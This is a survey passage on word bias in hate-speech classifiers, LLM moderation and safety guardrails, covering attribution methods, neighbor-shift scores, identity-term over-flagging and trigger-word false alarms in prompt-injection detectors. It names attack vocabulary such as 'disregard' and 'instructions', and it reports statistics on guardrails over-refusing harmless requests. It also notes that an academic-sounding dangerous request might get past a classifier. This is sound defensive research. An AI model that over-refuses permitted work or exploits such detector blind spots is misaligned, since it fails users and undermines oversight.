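### Tracing errors back to the training posts

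Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, start from a classifier's mistakes. Their method, training-feature attribution, looks for the words in the training data that contributed to those mistakes:

1. Collect posts that the classifier gets wrong.
2. For each one, find the training posts that influenced the prediction most. One way is to estimate how the prediction would change if a training post had more weight.
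3. Within those training posts, find the tokens most responsible for the influence.
4. List the tokens that come up most often.
5. Mask each of them in other posts and see how often the classifier's decision changes.

They applied this to a sample of the tweets that Davidson and colleagues collected with a hate-speech lexicon. After they excluded the lexicon's words, the top tokens were "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". PMI and the significance test from *Competency Problems* also ranked "trash" and "is" highly, along with "the" and the full stop.

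| Masked token | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| white | 33.3% |
| you | 13.6% |
| is | 12.5% |
| @ | 10.5% |
| ! | 7.6% |
| trash | 5.0% |
| a random token | 1.8% |

The classifier clearly relied on these tokens, but some of them may not be biases. "White" and "trash" probably come partly from the insult "white trash", and masking half of an insult should sometimes change the decision. "You" can also help show that a tweet is attacking someone.

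A test on film reviews had a clearer right answer. Some reviews contain a rating such as "8/10", and reversing the ratings changed 34% of a classifier's decisions. The best versions of the method put a number from 1 to 10 among the top five tokens for 98% or 99% of the reviews, while the worst did so for 48%. Numbers made up only a fifth of the top five tokens by PMI, but the comparison isn't fair because all the test reviews contained ratings, while PMI was calculated from the training data alone.

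Pezeshkpour and colleagues also planted words in the training reviews and asked nine graduate students to find them. The students succeeded 47% of the time with training-feature attribution and 32% of the time when they saw only the important words in the misclassified reviews. When they saw whole influential training reviews without highlighting, they succeeded 4% of the time and mostly gave up early.

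Besides the training posts, which counting also needs, the method requires access to the model's internals and a set of posts that exposes the bias. If nobody collects harmless tweets about football and runs the classifier on them, for example, the method has no mistakes on such tweets to trace.

### Comparing a word's neighbors before and after training

In a language model, a word's neighbors are the words with the most similar embeddings. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, compare a word's neighbors before and after training on labelled posts. If "people" is near "women" and "things" before training but near "idiots" afterward, the model has learned to treat "people" like an insult.

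They feed the word to the model by itself and find its 100 nearest neighbors, once before training and once after. The word's score is

spurious score = the average of |f(nₖ) − f(mₖ)| for k from 1 to 100

where nₖ is the kth nearest neighbor before training, mₖ is the kth nearest afterwards, and f is the probability of "toxic" that a classifier gives to a neighbor. A high score means that the new neighbors are much more toxic, or much less toxic, than the old ones.

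To test the score, Chew and colleagues selected news comments so that every comment with "people" was toxic. The word's score was 28.7 after training on these comments but only 2.8 after training on an unbiased sample. They then looked at words in a set of comments with no planted bias, half of them toxic:

| Word | Toxic share | Some neighbors before | Some neighbors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 89% | beard, bomb, dog | lesbians, foreigner, upsetting |
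| black | 76% | white, brown, silver | muslim, homosexual, fools |
| Canada | 94% | Spain, Australia, Italy | hypocrisy, ridiculous, stupid |

Only 8% of comments in the full collection are toxic, so 94% in this sample corresponds to about 58% there, which is surprisingly high for the name of a country. The early neighbors of "gay" are also odd, perhaps because the model is given the word without a sentence, a weakness SPCPD shares.

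Counting words would identify "gay" and probably "Canada" if these shares are right. But the high-scoring words also included "witches", "sprites" and "pitches", which are probably too rare in news comments to find this way. "Witches" and "pitches" may share a word piece with a common insult, like the surname and slur in the earlier example.

Three people judged the highest-scoring words. By majority vote, they labeled half of the top ten and 43% of the top 50 as spurious, so the list still needs sorting by hand.

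The method needs only the model before and after training, not the posts, so anyone who downloads a language model and a classifier built from it could use the method. Someone who pays for access to a commercial model usually has neither version.

Chew and colleagues also tried to stop words from drifting towards insults in the first place. One version adds a penalty to the training error:

penalty = λ × the sum of (θ − θ₀)² over all the model's parameters

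θ₀ is a parameter's value before training, θ is its current value, and λ sets the strength. With the planted bias in "people", an ordinary classifier got only 50.3% of unbiased comments containing the word right. The penalty raised this to 80.9%, close to the 82.2% of a classifier trained on unbiased data. It needs no list, but it also preserves any bias the language model already had. Ghosh and colleagues suspected such a bias in DistilBERT.

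### Do language models still over-flag identity terms?

People who can only send text to a model can still test it for word bias. In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) filled each of 333 *HateCheck* templates with the names of seven groups in turn. For each template, they measured how far each group's score was from the median. All the classifiers they tested gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to those about women and disabled people.

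The largest shift was 0.34, for ToxDect on sentences about Black people. Zhou and colleagues had trained ToxDect on partly corrected labels, but the corrections concerned dialect, so they may have done little to reduce bias around identity terms. The larger version of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that Meta built from a language model, was less biased than the smaller one.

Jin and colleagues also tested the classifiers on posts written by GPT-3.5, including 523 harmless posts that expressed negative emotions, such as sadness about racism. HateBERT, an older classifier, misclassified 68% of these 523 posts, Perspective 17%, and the larger Llama Guard 6%. But of the posts about Black people that the larger Llama Guard flagged as hateful, 12% were harmless, compared with at most about 1% for any other group.

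Reclaimed slurs might explain part of that difference. Wang and Song first saw a large gap in false alarms between groups in the full set of *HateCheck* posts, but their September 2026 test found little difference on identical sentences. In the full set, one of their models, GLM-5.3-Flash, flagged 10.4% of the harmless posts about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false alarms for Black people were posts with reclaimed slurs, which *HateCheck* includes for only some groups. On identical sentences, the excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

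Another model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, flagged 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate speech to criticize it. Its explanations often mentioned the quotation but still described the quoted words as objectionable. This happened about equally for all groups, so comparing identity terms would not have revealed it.

Offensive words have a much larger effect than identity terms. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, asked GPT-4o whether comments that people had labelled harmless were toxic. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, had sorted the comments by whether they contained offensive terms.

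| Source | Flagged, with offensive terms | Flagged, without | Share of false alarms without such terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| News comments | 48.8% | 5.6% | 70% |
| Reddit, Twitter and hate sites | 35.8% | 7.2% | 42% |
| Hate speech from several platforms | 73.2% | 7.9% | 26% |

Not all of these are real errors. The labels in the last row concern hate speech, so a vulgar personal insult could count as harmless there even though "toxic" describes it well. The rates also depend on how the model is asked. When GPT-4o instead rated the news comments from 1 to 5, and only ratings of 4 or higher counted as toxic, the first two rates fell to 17.5% and 0.9%.

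The last column shows how much a list of offensive words would miss. To see whether the topic of a comment also matters, Wang and colleagues added an introduction to 5,000 harmless comments. GPT-3.5 flagged 2.1% of them when the introduction was "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented", and 1.0% when "something" and "someone" replaced "politics" and "a Republican". The political introduction raised the rate from 5.6% to 6.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.60% to 0.76%, or eight more comments, for GPT-4. All of these models are now old. Across the eleven models in the study, larger ones generally flagged fewer harmless comments than smaller ones from the same source.

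### Trigger words in safety classifiers

Safety classifiers, which screen what people ask chatbots to do, can make the same kind of mistake with words like "kill" and "bomb". The XSTest question set includes harmless questions, such as how to kill a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its classifier flagged 4.8% of the harmless questions. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 4.0% for a later classifier. Both rates are consistent with a total of 250 harmless questions, in which case the difference is two questions.

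Some of the false alarms behind even these low rates may be defensible. *GLiGuard* (2026) examined another safety classifier's false alarms on other tests and found that many of the supposedly harmless requests mentioned things like covert poisoning or planned theft. But the classifier also flagged people who were merely discussing a sensitive subject.

Words can also trigger false alarms in detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a chatbot ignore its instructions. The test set NotInject consists of harmless requests containing one, two or three words typical of such attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives the share of them that several safety classifiers flagged:

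| Classifier | One trigger word | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.8% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% |

Each group has about 113 requests, so a rate of 3.5% is only four false alarms. The test is also fairly easy for classifiers that mainly look for harmful content rather than prompt injection. WildGuard and ShieldGemma did well here, but neither reliably matched community members' judgments about reclaimed slurs in Chance and Chang's test, so a low false-alarm rate for one kind of trigger word is weak evidence of a low rate for another.

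*InjecGuard* (2024) used word counts to find the trigger words in NotInject. It compared each word's frequency rank in a collection of attacks with its rank in ordinary requests, kept the words that were much more frequent in the attacks, and removed irrelevant ones. Language models then wrote harmless requests with the rest. This is close to what SOAC does, but *InjecGuard* used the words to test classifiers instead of deleting them from training data. It also didn't need the training data of the classifiers it tested, because any good collection of attacks would do.

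*PIDS-Bench* (2026) works in the opposite direction, starting from a trained detector and checking its words against ordinary text. It takes the words with the highest weights in a simple linear model and counts how often they occur in 872 harmless requests. Common words such as "and", "the" and "you" had the highest weights, followed by words typical of attacks, such as "disregard" and "instructions". Terms for overriding instructions occurred in 22.7% of the harmless requests, and terms for systems and tools in 39.2%. The detector assigned an attack probability of 0.85 to a request for help writing instructions that would resist an attack. Two other detectors in the study also flagged too many harmless requests, but the weights explain only the linear detector's errors.

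*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) tries to prevent word bias without first finding the biased words. Its training data includes 155,769 harmless texts written as counterparts to harmful ones, using the same sensitive vocabulary. A word like "bomb" should then be about equally common in harmful and harmless examples. But the harmless texts take the perspective of a scholar or someone defending against harm, so a classifier could learn to treat that style as a sign that a text is harmless. It might then pass a dangerous request that sounds academic, or flag a harmless one that doesn't.
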